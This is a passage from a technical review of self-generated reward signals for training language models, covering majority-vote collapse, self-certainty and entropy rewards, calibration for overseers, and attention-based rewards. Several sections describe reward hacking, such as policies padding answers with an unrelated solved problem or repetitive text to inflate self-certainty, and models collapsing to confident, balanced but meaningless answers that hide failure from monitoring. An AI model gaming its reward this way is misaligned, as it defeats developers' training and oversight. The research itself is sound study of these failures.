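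ε ≈ 1/(st)

Reducing the doubt from 1% to 0.1% takes about 900/s steps, and reducing it from 0.1% to 0.01% takes about 9,000/s. Under geometric convergence, both reductions would take the same number of steps. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) proves the same 1/t rate for the related case of training with the exact gradient, and shows that this rate cannot be improved without changing the method.

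The results differ because the proof by He and colleagues assumes that every update covers at least a fixed fraction of a full step. Near certainty, a full step is proportional to ε but a plain gradient step is proportional to ε², so the fraction covered shrinks toward zero and the assumption fails. The probability of the majority answer still converges to 1, but much more slowly.

Real training may be faster than this calculation suggests. On the four problems for which He and colleagues published the majority answer's share, the doubt fell from between 9% and 20% at step 20 to between 0.2% and 1.5% at step 50. If it had followed the 1/t rule at the pace of steps 20 to 30, two to four times as much would have remained. This is probably because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which gets smaller as the responses agree, so the updates don't shrink as fast as F does. Widely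 used optimizers such as Adam also enlarge steps when gradients are small. A developer deciding when to stop training therefore can't count on the slow final approach in the theory.

### The theory in simulation

Ding first tested the formula in simulations that included the random sampling, the votes and the random choice of batches. Half the problems initially leaned toward each answer, and 80% of the initial majorities were correct. With a coupling of 0.1 and an initial logit of 0.5, the fitted critical number was 536, close to the calculated 506. In runs that collapsed, the reward rose to 0.999 while accuracy fell from 80% to 50%, which is chance level for a yes-or-no question. Near the threshold, some runs collapsed and others with identical settings did not, depending on random variation within roughly the first 100 passes through the data.

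The other predictions mostly held too:

- Raising the coupling from 0.035 to 0.28 lowered the critical number from 5,750 to 60. The decline was slightly steeper than the formula suggests, so a coupling of 0.2 gave about 100 problems instead of 126.
- Increasing the batch size from 8 to 128 only raised the critical number from 355 to 765.
- When all problems started at logits of 1.4 or more, none changed its answer, even in much longer runs. But when 30% of the problems started undecided and the rest confident, the model still collapsed, at about 14,700 problems.

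Under GRPO, taking 16 samples per problem instead of three raised the critical number of problems from 548 to 1,557. He and colleagues found that more samples bring collapse sooner, which seems to conflict with this result, but they measured how soon the model collapsed on one very large set, not how many problems it took to cause collapse. Taking more samples could raise the critical number and still speed up collapse on sets well above it.

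The choice of optimizer matters more when applying the formula. With Adam, the critical number at a coupling of 0.2 was 899, about nine times as high as with plain gradient steps, so the fitted threshold of 2.6 does not simply carry over to a language model trained with Adam.

### Tests on a small Transformer

In a real network, problems affect each other through many parameters at once. In Ding's version of the theory for networks, training on one problem can also make the model more confident in its existing answers to other problems, whichever answers those are. This coupling protects against collapse because it shortens the time during which a shared bias can grow. If the coupling is strong enough, the model doesn't collapse however many problems it trains on.

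Ding tested this on a small Transformer, the type of network used in language models. The network received six digits and had to decide whether the sum of the first three was greater than the sum of the last three. It first learned the task from labelled examples, reaching 82% to 92% accuracy, and then trained on its own majority votes.

In one design, Ding removed the shared bias by running the network twice, once with the two halves of the input swapped, and subtracting one output from the other. A change that raises the output equally for every input then cancels out. None of the 168 runs with this design collapsed. When Ding added a strong shared bias back, 335 of 336 runs collapsed. This is the best evidence that collapse in these networks requires a direction that moves all answers together. Ordinary networks, which have such a direction, collapsed more often as the training set grew.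 In one setting, none of six runs collapsed with 16 problems, while all six did with 512 or more.

The theory was much less reliable at predicting how often collapse would happen. Ding measured each network's couplings before the majority-vote training and put them into the simulation. Over all 924 runs, the average predicted probability of collapse was 46%, but 71% of the runs collapsed. Ding also compared the predicted probability with the share of runs that collapsed for each combination of network settings and training-set size. The two were on the same side of 50% in 71% of the combinations, while always predicting collapse would have been right in 73%.

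The predictions ranked the runs fairly well by risk, mainly by separating the networks with no shared bias from the rest. But they nearly always erred by predicting too little collapse, which is the more dangerous kind of error in a safety check. For one network, the theory predicted essentially no growth of a shared bias, yet 17 of its 42 runs collapsed.

The couplings change as the network learns, which is part of the problem. In one case the protective coupling fell from 0.42 to 0.07 during the first pass through the data. The couplings in the ordinary networks changed much less, so this doesn't explain why those networks also collapsed more often than predicted.

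Ding did not test pretrained language models, but there is some evidence that measurements made before training are informative for them too. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *The Race Is Decided Early!*, trained three such models on multiple-choice questions with majority-vote rewards, adjusting a small set of added parameters. Before training, they calculated which answer the model would settle on for each question, accounting for how training on one answer would affect the others. These forecasts were more accurate than those of a standard statistical model fitted to the outcomes afterwards.

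They also show that when two answers start close together, chance in the first few votes can decide which one wins. In one worked example, the initial runner-up wins 30% of the time. The experiments used at most 64 questions at once, fewer than the number at which He and colleagues saw collapse, so they don't test Ding's critical number.

### Rewarding balanced answers

If a shared bias causes the collapse, a developer could try to penalize it. Ding tested a marginal-entropy bonus, which pools the model's answers across a batch and rewards an even split between "yes" and "no". The model can still become certain about each problem, as long as the answers balance overall. According to the theory, any bonus weight above 0.5 stops the shared bias from growing.

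In the simulations, no run with a bonus weight of 0.5 or more collapsed on sets of up to 8,192 problems, and accuracy stayed near its initial level. In the small Transformer, seven of eight runs collapsed without the bonus, and none of 24 did with a weight of 0.5 or more. But accuracy still fell to about 50%, and the networks gave confident, evenly balanced answers that were almost unrelated to the task.

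The bonus blocks only a bias toward a single answer. A network has other shared directions, which push some groups of problems toward "yes" and others toward "no". Once the bonus suppressed the strongest direction, another dominated, and the network learned an arbitrary rule that kept the answers balanced. An even split is also the wrong target when most of the correct answers are the same.

This failure would be harder to notice than ordinary collapse. A developer who only watched for repeated answers would have seen a normal mixture of "yes" and "no", and the majority-vote reward rises in a failed run too. The failure showed up in an accuracy test on 2,000 labelled problems that Ding had kept out of training.

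## Self-certainty and entropy: rewarding the model for being sure

A majority vote works only when a question has a short final answer that a program can compare across responses. Confidence can be computed for any response, because a language model assigns a probability to every token it writes. Intuitor, the method introduced in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (Zhao, Kang and colleagues, 2025), uses a measure of confidence called self-certainty as the only reward in GRPO.

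### How self-certainty works

Before it writes a token, the model computes a probability pⱼ for every token j in a vocabulary of V tokens. Self-certainty measures how far this distribution is from the uniform distribution U, which gives every token a probability of 1/V:

KL(U ‖ p) = −(1/V) × Σⱼ ln(V × pⱼ)

The self-certainty of a response is the average of this number over all its tokens. The table shows it for a vocabulary of four tokens. The last column gives the entropy, which is high when a distribution is spread out.

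| Next-token probabilities | Self-certainty | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0 | 1.39 |
| 0.70, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.43 | 0.94 |
| 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 2.08 | 0.17 |
| 0.50, 0.498, 0.001, 0.001 | 2.42 | 0.71 |

The flat distribution scores 0 and the peaked one 2.08, as the name suggests. Surprisingly, the last row, where the model is split between two tokens, has higher self-certainty than the row where it is 97% sure of one. The formula gives every token in the vocabulary equal weight, so the score mostly reflects how little probability the model gives the unlikely ones. Entropy weights each token by its own probability and ranks these two rows in the opposite order. *No Free Lunch* (2025) describes the whole family of confidence rewards as measuring how close a distribution is to having all its probability on one token, which fits entropy better than self-certainty.

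Intuitor samples seven responses to each problem and uses each response's self-certainty as its GRPO reward. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, so only differences in self-certainty between the seven responses matter.

### What Intuitor achieved

In their main experiment, Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small pretrained model, on the 7,500 training problems of the MATH dataset. They compared self-certainty as a reward with rewards based on an answer key and on a majority vote. The table shows accuracy in percent.

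| Benchmark | Before training | Answer key | Majority vote | Self-certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 67.3 | 82.6 | 82.0 | 79.2 |
| MATH-500 | 54.4 | 63.6 | 63.6 | 61.2 |
| LiveCodeBench (writing programs) | 9.3 | 8.5 | 8.6 | 15.3 |
| CRUXEval-O (predicting a program's output) | 23.6 | 34.1 | 29.9 | 41.6 |

Training with self-certainty came close to training with the answer key in mathematics and did better in programming, although the training data contained no programming problems. The researchers think this is because self-certainty scores the whole response instead of only the final answer, which encourages the model to write out its reasoning before the code. The 7-billion-parameter model showed no such advantage in programming, scoring 19.0% on LiveCodeBench with self-certainty and 20.0% with the answer key. It scored 75.0% on MATH-500 with either method.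 A Llama model with 3 billion parameters improved in mathematics from 43.6% to 47.6% with self-certainty and to 49.4% with the answer key.

Some of the improvement probably comes from learning to follow the prompt's format. Before training, the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model often answered chat-style prompts with repetitive nonsense and scored 9.0% on MATH-500. Afterwards it scored 53.0%, and much of that jump may come from learning to answer coherently. The known tendency of Qwen models to improve on arbitrary rewards does not fully explain the gains, because the 3B model's performance fell sharply when Zhao and colleagues gave it random rewards in the same setup.

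### Two ways to break it

To find out what kept training stable, the researchers changed one part of the method at a time. In one test they dropped GRPO and adjusted the model's parameters to raise self-certainty directly. Accuracy rose at first and then collapsed, whereas with GRPO it stayed stable in the runs they showed.

Direct optimization can change any next-token distribution in whatever way raises the score, for instance by pushing the probabilities of unlikely tokens even closer to zero. GRPO instead treats the score as a fixed weight that determines only whether a sampled response becomes more or less likely. Raising the score of every response equally has no effect under GRPO.

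In the other test, a frozen copy of the original model computed the self-certainty. After about 100 updates, the policy had learned to append an unrelated, already solved problem to its answer. The added text was easy to predict, so it raised the average self-certainty. Responses became much longer and accuracy collapsed. This did not happen when the current policy scored its own responses, and Zhao and colleagues concluded that a signal that changes with the policy prevents such exploitation.

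Updating the scorer during training may make padding less likely, but it does not remove the formula's incentive to pad. When the researchers trained a larger 7B model with the original settings, it solved the given problem and then went on to an unrelated one, more and more often as training continued, even though the current policy was computing the rewards. They stopped this with a simpler prompt, a lower learning rate and more responses per problem.

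### What happened in longer runs

Most of Intuitor's published runs were short, at 58 steps for the smaller models, 117 for the larger ones and 50 for a version trained on programming problems. *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) repeated the method on other models for up to 115 steps. Qwen3-1.7B reached 73.4% on the MATH test problems at step 30 and fell to 0% by step 80. Over those 50 steps, its average self-certainty rose from 55.0 to 61.5. Accuracy also fell to zero as self-certainty rose in a run with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct.

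These collapses happened within the number of steps that Zhao and colleagues had found safe for other models, so the length of training doesn't fully explain them. The learning rate may also have contributed, since smaller updates seem to postpone the problem. Lu and colleagues used 0.000003. At that rate, Zhao and colleagues had seen the 7B model improve briefly and then deteriorate, while at 0.000001 it trained without trouble. The lower rate was the default for He and colleagues, and in their experiments self-certainty declined only gradually over one pass through DAPO-17k, or about 270 steps.

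Lu and colleagues also constructed a small example in which accuracy on a single problem first rises and then falls. The model begins its response with B, C or W, and only C is correct. The continuation after each is fixed, with low confidence after B, higher confidence after C and the highest after W. Training on self-certainty therefore moves probability from B to C and then toward W. In the table, θ stands for the progress of training.

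| θ | B (wrong) | C (correct) | W (wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 19% | 1% |
| 1 | 58% | 37% | 5% |
| 2.2 | 24% | 52% | 24% |
| 4 | 2% | 25% | 73% |
| 6 | <1% | 4% | 95% |

A developer who stopped at θ = 2.2 would report a large improvement. The average self-certainty keeps rising after that point, while the chance of a correct answer falls toward zero. The example leaves out the KL penalty and is far simpler than a language model, so it proves only that this can happen.

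It also shows a difference from majority voting, where, under the sharpening theorem, the answer that is most common at the start wins. Here an answer that starts at 1% wins, because the reward depends on how confidently the model writes after choosing an answer, not on how often it chooses that answer. He et al. acknowledge that their general argument for sharpening does not carry over directly to self-certainty, since a very unlikely response can also score highly. A developer therefore can't predict the outcome just from which answers the model prefers before training.

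### Five rewards and how they fail

He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with five different rewards and tuned the settings for each one separately. Besides majority voting and self-certainty, they tested these three:

- the probability of the whole response, which is the product of its token probabilities
- the average log-probability of the tokens in the response, which they call trajectory-level entropy
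- the average entropy of the next-token distributions with a minus sign, so that low entropy earns a high reward.

The probability reward led to very short answers. Both entropy rewards led to repetition. A calculation with three made-up responses shows why.

| Response | Probability | Average log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens, each with probability 0.80 | 0.11 | −0.223 |
| 100 tokens, each with probability 0.90 | 0.000027 | −0.105 |
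| The same 100 tokens, then 300 repetitive ones at 0.99 | 0.0000013 | −0.034 |

Every additional token multiplies the response's probability by a number below 1, so the short response scores much higher even though the model is less sure of each token in it. Averaging over tokens removes this penalty on length but can reward longer responses, because repeated text is easy to predict and adding enough of it raises the average without changing the answer. Average entropy has the same weakness, because the next-token distribution is sharply peaked when the model repeats itself.

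He et al. suggest that correcting the probability reward for length would probably reduce its bias toward short answers. But the usual correction produces the average log-probability, the reward that led to repetition in their experiment. Zhao et al. also saw both failures. Training Qwen2.5-3B on the uncorrected log-probability quickly shortened its responses, while training the 1.5B model on the corrected version made them too long. With an entropy reward, the 1.5B model ended up writing the same character whatever the prompt.

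Majority voting and self-certainty deteriorated most slowly. A majority vote depends only on the final answer, so text earns no reward just for being short or repetitive. He et al. attribute the slower decline of self-certainty to its comparison with a uniform distribution, which makes it less aggressive than rewarding probability directly. The four-token example is consistent with this. A model can score well while two words remain plausible, so the reward pushes less directly toward a single continuation.

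However, self-certainty is still an average over tokens, and it does not rule out repetition. In the longer runs by Lu and colleagues, the most frequent word in an Intuitor response made up 9.1% of the text at the best checkpoint (a saved version of the model) and 11.5% at the last one. One problem required adding up the proper divisors of 284, then the proper divisors of that sum. The last checkpoint computed 284 ÷ 2 = 142, left 142 out of its list of divisors, and then confirmed the incomplete list several times. Its wrong answer had a self-certainty of 101.6, higher than the 93.7 of the earlier checkpoint's correct answer.

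### Selective Internal Feedback

Lu and colleagues designed their own method, Selective Internal Feedback (SIF), to make self-certainty last longer as a reward. They suspected that a single average hides too much. When they rewarded only the most certain tenth of each response's tokens, accuracy rose quickly and later fell a long way. Rewarding the least certain tenth preserved more of the early gain. SIF therefore compares responses at several levels of certainty:

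1. The policy writes eight responses to a problem. The method ignores any response shorter than 550 tokens.
2. For each remaining response, a program sorts the tokens from most to least certain and averages their self-certainty in ten windows of 100 tokens, spread evenly over the sorted list.
3. One response beats another if its average is higher in at least eight of the ten windows.
4. A response gets a reward of 1 if it beats at least three quarters of the others, and 0 if it does not. If all the rewards are equal, the problem contributes nothing to the update.

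After 115 training steps on MATH, the researchers tested the final models on 12 mathematics and science benchmarks. They compared these models with the best Intuitor checkpoints, which they had chosen using labelled validation problems. The table shows average accuracy in percent.

| Model | Before training | Intuitor, best | SIF, final | Answer key, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 24.7 | 24.9 | 26.2 | 27.6 |
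| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 24.0 | 34.5 | 39.2 | 36.1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 39.2 | 43.5 | 45.3 | 43.8 |

SIF did better than Intuitor on all three models, even though Intuitor's stopping point was chosen using labels. It also beat training on the answer key on both Qwen models. Using fewer responses or a yes-or-no reward does not by itself explain the improvement. With Intuitor's original reward, randomly discarding 40% of the responses still left Qwen3-1.7B at 15.1% accuracy after 115 steps. Giving a reward of 1 to the two responses with the highest average self-certainty raised accuracy to 75.9% at step 20, but it fell to 6.1% by the end of training.

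One of the paper's ablations shows how misleading short tests can be. Lu and colleagues removed the windows and compared responses by average self-certainty instead. After 40 steps of training on benchmark questions, average accuracy was 46.8%, only half a point below the full method. But this variant rewards a response only if it beats three quarters of the other seven, which means at least six, so it rewards the top two by average self-certainty. The same rule ended at 6.1% in the longer run on MATH.

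The evidence so far suggests that SIF delays the decline, but it can't show that SIF prevents it. With SIF, Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy on its training batches fell from 75.2% mid-run to 71.1% at the end, a much smaller drop than Intuitor's, from 68.6% to 24.6%. The run lasted only 115 steps, whereas the most stable majority-vote run by He and colleagues took about 1,000 steps to collapse. Lu and colleagues offer no guarantee of stability.

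The windows do not prevent padding either. Suppose a policy adds 1,000 tokens to a 1,000-token response, and the model is more certain of every added token than of any original one. The padded version then beats the original in nine of the ten windows and ties in the last, which contains the same 100 least certain tokens in both versions. The policy might take a long time to learn this, but the reward still favors padding.

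### Letting an answer key decide when confidence helps

Developers who have an answer key can use confidence more selectively. *Know When to Explore* (Li, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) adds a small certainty term to the ordinary reward for correct answers. The term penalizes certainty when more than 40% of the model's responses to a problem are wrong, and rewards it when fewer are. The reasoning is that when the model cannot solve a problem, its most confident attempts are probably dead ends, so it needs to try something else.

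For Qwen2.5-7B, this raised accuracy by 2.9 points on AIME 2024 and 1.3 points on AIME 2025 compared with GRPO alone. Li and colleagues also found that switching the sign worked better than always rewarding certainty or always penalizing it. Intuitor cannot make this switch because it has no answer key for separating hard problems from easy ones.

The order of training can matter too. Zhao and colleagues trained the 3B model for one pass on self-certainty and then one pass on true answers, and it scored 67.2% on MATH-500, compared with 64.4% after two passes on true answers. Training on both signals at once, weighted equally, did worse than training on true answers alone.

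### Whether confidence still warns an overseer

An overseer can use a model's confidence in two ways. They can automatically accept every answer above some threshold, such as 90%, which works only if the stated confidence matches the real accuracy. Or they can review the least confident answers first, which only requires wrong answers to have lower confidence than right ones.

Researchers measure these properties separately. Expected calibration error (ECE) groups answers by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups, so 0 is perfect. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

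Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 70 right, including 45 of the 50 in group A and 25 of the 50 in group B. Only its confidence in these answers changes from one row of the table to the next.

| Confidence in A and B | ECE | AUROC | Errors accepted at 90% | Errors found by checking 50 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 and 0.50 | 0 | 0.74 | 5 | 25 |
| 0.99 and 0.95 | 0.27 | 0.74 | 30 | 25 |
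| 0.70 and 0.70 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 15 on average |

In the middle row, confidence is no longer calibrated, but the ranking of answers by confidence is preserved. A reviewer who starts with the least confident answers finds as many errors as before, but all 30 errors now pass the automatic threshold. In the last row, confidence is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help the reviewer choose which answers to check.

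ECE may also improve during reinforcement learning simply because accuracy rises, as *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) warns. A model that always reports 90% confidence goes from an ECE of 0.30 to 0.10 when its accuracy improves from 60% to 80%, although its confidence still doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

No study appears to have measured both ranking and calibration after training on self-certainty. In the most relevant result, Zhao and colleagues found that Intuitor models gave higher self-certainty to right answers than to wrong ones on MATH-500, and separated the two better than models trained with an answer key did. This is encouraging, but those models were still working well. The researchers did not measure calibration, and self-certainty isn't a probability, so a developer would first have to work out what accuracy each score corresponds to.

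Any such conversion can go out of date during training. In the failed Qwen3-1.7B run by Lu and colleagues, average self-certainty was higher at 0% accuracy than it had been at 73%. A threshold chosen at step 30 would have accepted many wrong answers at step 80. Ranking answers by self-certainty could not have helped by then, because there were no right answers left. An overseer would most need to measure how well self-certainty ranks right answers above wrong ones between those two steps.

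Sumit and colleagues measured both properties in a study of recursive self-training, though they fine-tuned a model on its own answers rather than rewarding confidence. They first corrected the original model's overconfidence by rescaling its outputs with a single number, called a temperature. After five rounds of self-training, with the same temperature, the model's average confidence exceeded its accuracy by about five percentage points. AUROC hardly changed, falling from 0.711 to 0.704.

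The stable AUROC doesn't reflect the loss of accuracy described earlier among the most confident answers, because AUROC counts all pairs of right and wrong answers equally. Average precision, which gives more weight to the most confident answers, fell from 0.782 to 0.741. An overseer who reviews only the least confident answers would have noticed little of this loss.

An overall shift in confidence is fairly easy to correct. Without using new labels, Sumit and colleagues chose a temperature each round that made the model's average entropy match that of the corrected original. In a variant that had become strongly underconfident, this reduced ECE from 0.147 to 0.094, close to the 0.091 they got by using labels again. But changing the temperature generally can't repair a poor ranking. In a single run, they also trained only on the more confident half of the model's answers. This made the model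 overconfident by almost five points, whereas training on a random half had almost no effect. Intuitor's reward also favors more confident responses, so this result gives some reason to expect similar overconfidence from it.

Calibration can also improve while ranking gets worse. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that standard reinforcement learning on the confidence a model states in words improved its ECE but worsened its AUROC. A developer who tracked only calibration would have missed that the model's confidence had become worse at distinguishing its correct answers from its mistakes.

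GRPO can cause some of this damage by itself. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) trained models to predict random outcomes in synthetic data, using the true outcomes for the reward. With GRPO's usual division by the standard deviation, ECE was 0.239 and AUROC was 0.750. Without it, ECE was 0.002 and AUROC was 0.823. Accuracy was 75.1% in both cases. Intuitor uses the same division, so testing how self-certainty rewards affect confidence would require a comparison run that uses GRPO with an answer key.

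## Attention weights as a training signal

A confidence reward gives a whole response one score, whereas attention weights are more detailed, with a separate weight for each earlier token or part of an image. Developers have used these weights to choose the words in a response that training should change most, and directly as a reward.

### How AttentionPO works

DPO treats every token in a response alike. If one response is better because it contains the right number, training also raises the probability of the ordinary words around that number. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention*, proposed giving the important tokens more weight. Their method, AttentionPO, estimates importance from the starting model's own attention:

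1. The starting model reads a prompt with two responses and names the better one with a single letter, A or B. The prompt doesn't reveal which response the training data mark as preferred.
2. A program records how strongly this letter, the verdict token, attends to each token of the two responses. It uses the model's last layer and averages over that layer's attention heads, the parallel units that each compute their own attention weights.
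3. The model judges the pair again with the responses in the opposite order, and the program averages the two sets of weights.
4. The program rescales the weights so that they add up to 1 within each response.
5. DPO trains on the pair, with each token's contribution multiplied by its weight.

Language models also tend to give the first token a lot of attention, whatever it is. Researchers call this an attention sink. In one of the models, the first token of a response received 12.6% of the weight and the second received 3.4%. AttentionPO therefore resets the first token's weight to the average in responses of at least five tokens.

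Plain DPO scores a response by adding up log(π/π₀) over its tokens and multiplying by β. AttentionPO uses

β × n × Σ aₜ log(π(yₜ)/π₀(yₜ))

where n is the number of tokens in the response and aₜ is the attention weight of token yₜ. Each token's multiplier is n × aₜ, and the multipliers average 1. If all the weights are equal, the formula is plain DPO.

Suppose the preferred answer to "What is 17 × 24?" is "The product is 408" and the rejected one is "I think it's 398". Counting each word as one token, the preferred response might get these weights:

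| Token | Attention weight | Multiplier in DPO | Multiplier in AttentionPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.10 | 1 | 0.4 |
| product | 0.20 | 1 | 0.8 |
| is | 0.10 | 1 | 0.4 |
| 408 | 0.60 | 1 | 2.4 |

Suppose the rejected response has the same four weights, and training raises the log-probability of the preferred response by 1 and lowers that of the rejected one by 1. With β = 0.1, the DPO loss falls from 0.693 to 0.598, wherever in the responses the change occurs. The AttentionPO loss falls most when the whole change is in the two numbers. It then falls to 0.482, compared with 0.641 when the change is spread evenly over the other words.

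If the data had wrongly marked 398 as preferred, the same weights would have concentrated training on making 398 more likely. The weights determine which parts of a response training focuses on, but which response it favors depends on the preference label. The model's own verdict doesn't affect that label, because AttentionPO keeps the attention weights and discards the letter the model gives as its verdict.

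The labels came from graders outside the model being trained, though these graders can be wrong. For one Llama 3 model, GPT-4 had graded responses by several models. For the other, a separate reward model had scored five of that model's own responses. The attention weights come from a frozen copy of the starting model, so the self-reinforcing loop of majority voting doesn't arise.

Huang and colleagues also prove a limit on how far their solution can be from the true optimum of the weighted objective, but the limit is too loose to be informative in practice. In their data, the heaviest token in a preferred response had an average weight of 0.124, and the average length was 269 tokens, which gives a multiplier of about 33. At that length, if the policy can change a token's log-probability by 0.01, the theorem limits the distance to about 19, even though the distance can't exceed 1 anyway.

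### Results and the most heavily weighted tokens

The table shows results for both Llama 3 models, each with 8 billion parameters. AlpacaEval (adjusted for length) and Arena-Hard give the percentage of comparisons won against older versions of GPT-4. MT-Bench gives a score from 1 to 10.

| Model | Benchmark | Before training | DPO | AttentionPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct | AlpacaEval | 33.6 | 49.0 | 60.8 |
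| Instruct | Arena-Hard | 37.6 | 54.0 | 52.1 |
| Instruct | MT-Bench | 6.78 | 6.73 | 7.19 |
| Base-SFT | AlpacaEval | 9.2 | 22.9 | 21.6 |
| Base-SFT | Arena-Hard | 9.9 | 38.5 | 49.7 |
| Base-SFT | MT-Bench | 5.47 | 6.54 | 6.52 |

AttentionPO did much better than DPO on one benchmark for each model and roughly as well on most of the others. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, judged the responses on all three benchmarks, so the results show which responses it rated higher, not how many were true.

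When the Base-SFT model trained with weights from the stronger Instruct model, its Arena-Hard score rose further, to 58.2. The Instruct model scored only 45.7 when trained with the Base-SFT model's weights, well below plain DPO, so poor weights can be worse than none. Written ratings can also serve as weights. In another test, the model rated the importance of each part of a response from 1 to 5. Training with these ratings gave an Arena-Hard score of 61.4, higher than with attention weights, but slightly lower scores on the other two benchmarks.

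Words that state a judgement got some of the highest weights. For the Base-SFT model, the top ten tokens in preferred responses included "True", "False", "Yes", "No", "Neutral", "Positive" and "Negative". The Instruct model's list also included the beginnings of negations, such as "doesn" and "wouldn". This suggests that the verdict token attends to the places where a response states its answer, and it would make sense to concentrate training there.

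However, response length may explain part of the pattern. The weights in a response add up to 1, so the average token in a five-token response has a weight of 0.20, which is higher than the 0.124 for "True", the top token on the list. "Neutral" and "Positive" are typical answers to classification questions, and those answers are often very short. Ranking tokens by their multipliers instead would correct for length. Even then, a high weight would not show that the word was correct, since a wrong "Yes" commits a response to an answer as much as a right one does.

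### Rewarding attention to an image

Attention can also serve as the reward itself. Lilienthal, Mukherjee and Horawalavithana (2026), in *Reward Design for Physical Reasoning in Vision-Language Models*, trained vision-language models on physics problems with diagrams. Their attention-mask reward needs no labels. For every token the model writes, a program takes the last layer's attention to each patch of the image and rescales it to run from 0 to 1. It scores this map against a mask that marks every non-white pixel as content. The reward is the average score over all the tokens in the response, and GRPO compares eight responses to each problem. Unlike AttentionPO, this method reads attention from the model being trained.

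Lilienthal and colleagues describe the reward as the share of attention on image content, but their formula rescales the attention and divides by the area of the content instead of the total attention. Take an image with two blank patches and two content patches. If all the attention goes to one content patch, the share on content is 100%, but the reward is only 0.5. If both content patches and one blank patch get equal attention, the share falls to 67%, but the reward rises to 1. The formula can therefore favor attention spread across the whole diagram over attention to the part that matters. The rescaling also hides how much attention the image gets compared with the text.

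The first version of the study, from April 2026, used Granite Vision 3.3, a model with 2 billion parameters, and multiple-choice questions with four options. These are the best single runs:

| Training | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 21.7 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 43.3 |
| Format reward (using the required answer layout) | 30.4 |
| Attention reward | 35.2 |
| Rubric reward (answer, physical principle and unit) | 44.0 |
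| Format and answer accuracy | 46.0 |
| Format, answer accuracy and attention | 46.2 |

Accuracy on questions about spatial relations was 50% with the attention reward and 27% with the format reward alone. The attention reward did worse than the format reward in thermodynamics and in waves and acoustics. The researchers suggest that attending closely to the image competes with the symbolic reasoning these subjects need. But the averages over each method's five best runs don't consistently support this. In waves and acoustics, the attention reward averaged 29% and the format reward 12%, and the attention reward's results varied by more than 20 points between runs.

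A revision in October 2026 added tests of two other models on open-ended questions from three physics benchmarks. The table gives each method's average scores, in percent, over its three best runs.

| Reward | Gemma 4 E2B | Molmo2-O 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.6 | 8.2 |
| Format | 10.1 | 6.1 |
| Format and attention | 8.0 | 6.2 |
| Format and accuracy | 20.9 | 10.7 |
| Format, accuracy and attention | 20.1 | 11.5 |
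| Rubric | 20.0 | 5.8 |

Adding the attention reward never changed the average by more than the usual variation between runs. The accuracy reward, which depends on reference answers, had a much larger effect.

Adding the attention reward to the format and accuracy rewards made attention more concentrated in Molmo2-O, lowering the entropy of the attention map from 0.773 to 0.683. In Gemma, training on format and accuracy alone lowered entropy from 0.615 to 0.514, and adding the attention reward lowered it only slightly further, to 0.499.

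Two control experiments help explain what the reward teaches. The first made the reward erratic by adding random noise to the attention map before the reward was computed. With the smallest amount of noise, the score on the main benchmark fell from 9.7% to 5.0%, which is worse than the 8.5% from training without any attention reward. The second kept the reward consistent but replaced the content mask, which covers the diagram, with randomly chosen patches that stayed the same for a given image. The random masks worked about as well as the real one, which is strong evidence that any benefit doesn't come from directing attention to the right content.

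The choice of heads might be part of the problem. *Look Where You Say You're Looking* (2026) also adds an attention reward to a reward for correct answers, but it first selects a small set of heads by testing each one on the base model. It cites evidence that attention in layers 20 to 28 best matches the image region being described. The physics study averages attention over every head in the last layer, which could miss this match.

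### Attention and preference pairs

A purer form of self-labelling would use attention alone to rank the two responses in a preference pair, but published examples are hard to find. *MIA-DPO* (Liu, Zang and colleagues, 2024) comes closest, though it uses attention to choose only the rejected response.

Each training example combined an ordinary question about one image with unrelated images, so a question might ask for the color of the car in Image 2. The model answered, and a program measured what fraction of its attention to the images went to the right one. With two images, an answer became a rejected response if this fraction was 0.7 or lower. With five images, the threshold was 0.5. The preferred response was the reference answer from the original dataset. The method therefore uses ground truth twice, in the reference answer and in the developer's knowledge of which image matters.

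The method raised average accuracy on five multi-image benchmarks from 40.4% to 43.4% for one model and from 53.6% to 57.9% for another. Liu and colleagues did not compare it with rejecting answers at random, so it is unclear how much attention contributed. Training the model to prefer reference answers to its own could account for much of the gain. The threshold can also reject a correct answer because the model's attention was scattered. A filter for pairs with nearly identical wording removes some of these cases, but it can miss correct answers that are worded differently.

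*P²-DPO* (2026) builds on the observation that a model's attention maps often locate the relevant part of an image even when the model describes something that isn't there. It uses the attention map to enhance the image, has the reference model answer again, and treats the new answer as the preferred one. The method uses attention to help produce the preferred answer, but not to compare it with the other. If a developer ranked answers by the share of attention on the relevant object, a wrong answer of "red" with 80% of the attention on the right car would rank above a correct answer of "white" with 55%.

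### Does attention explain a model's output?

These cases are relevant to an older dispute, which Huang and colleagues summarize. Early studies found attention heads that track linguistic relations, such as which noun a pronoun refers to, and treated attention as evidence of how a model reasons. In 2019, Jain and Wallace and, separately, Serrano and Smith challenged this view with evidence that attention can change without changing a model's predictions. Others replied that attention is still a useful, if incomplete, diagnostic signal.

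The arithmetic of a single attention head shows how both sides can be right. A head multiplies a value from each token by that token's attention weight and adds the results. With values of 2, 2 and 5, the weights 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3 give an output of 2.9, and so do the weights 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3. The most attended token is different, but the rest of the network receives the same number. If the first two values were different, swapping their weights would change the output, so how much attention weights matter depends on the values they multiply.

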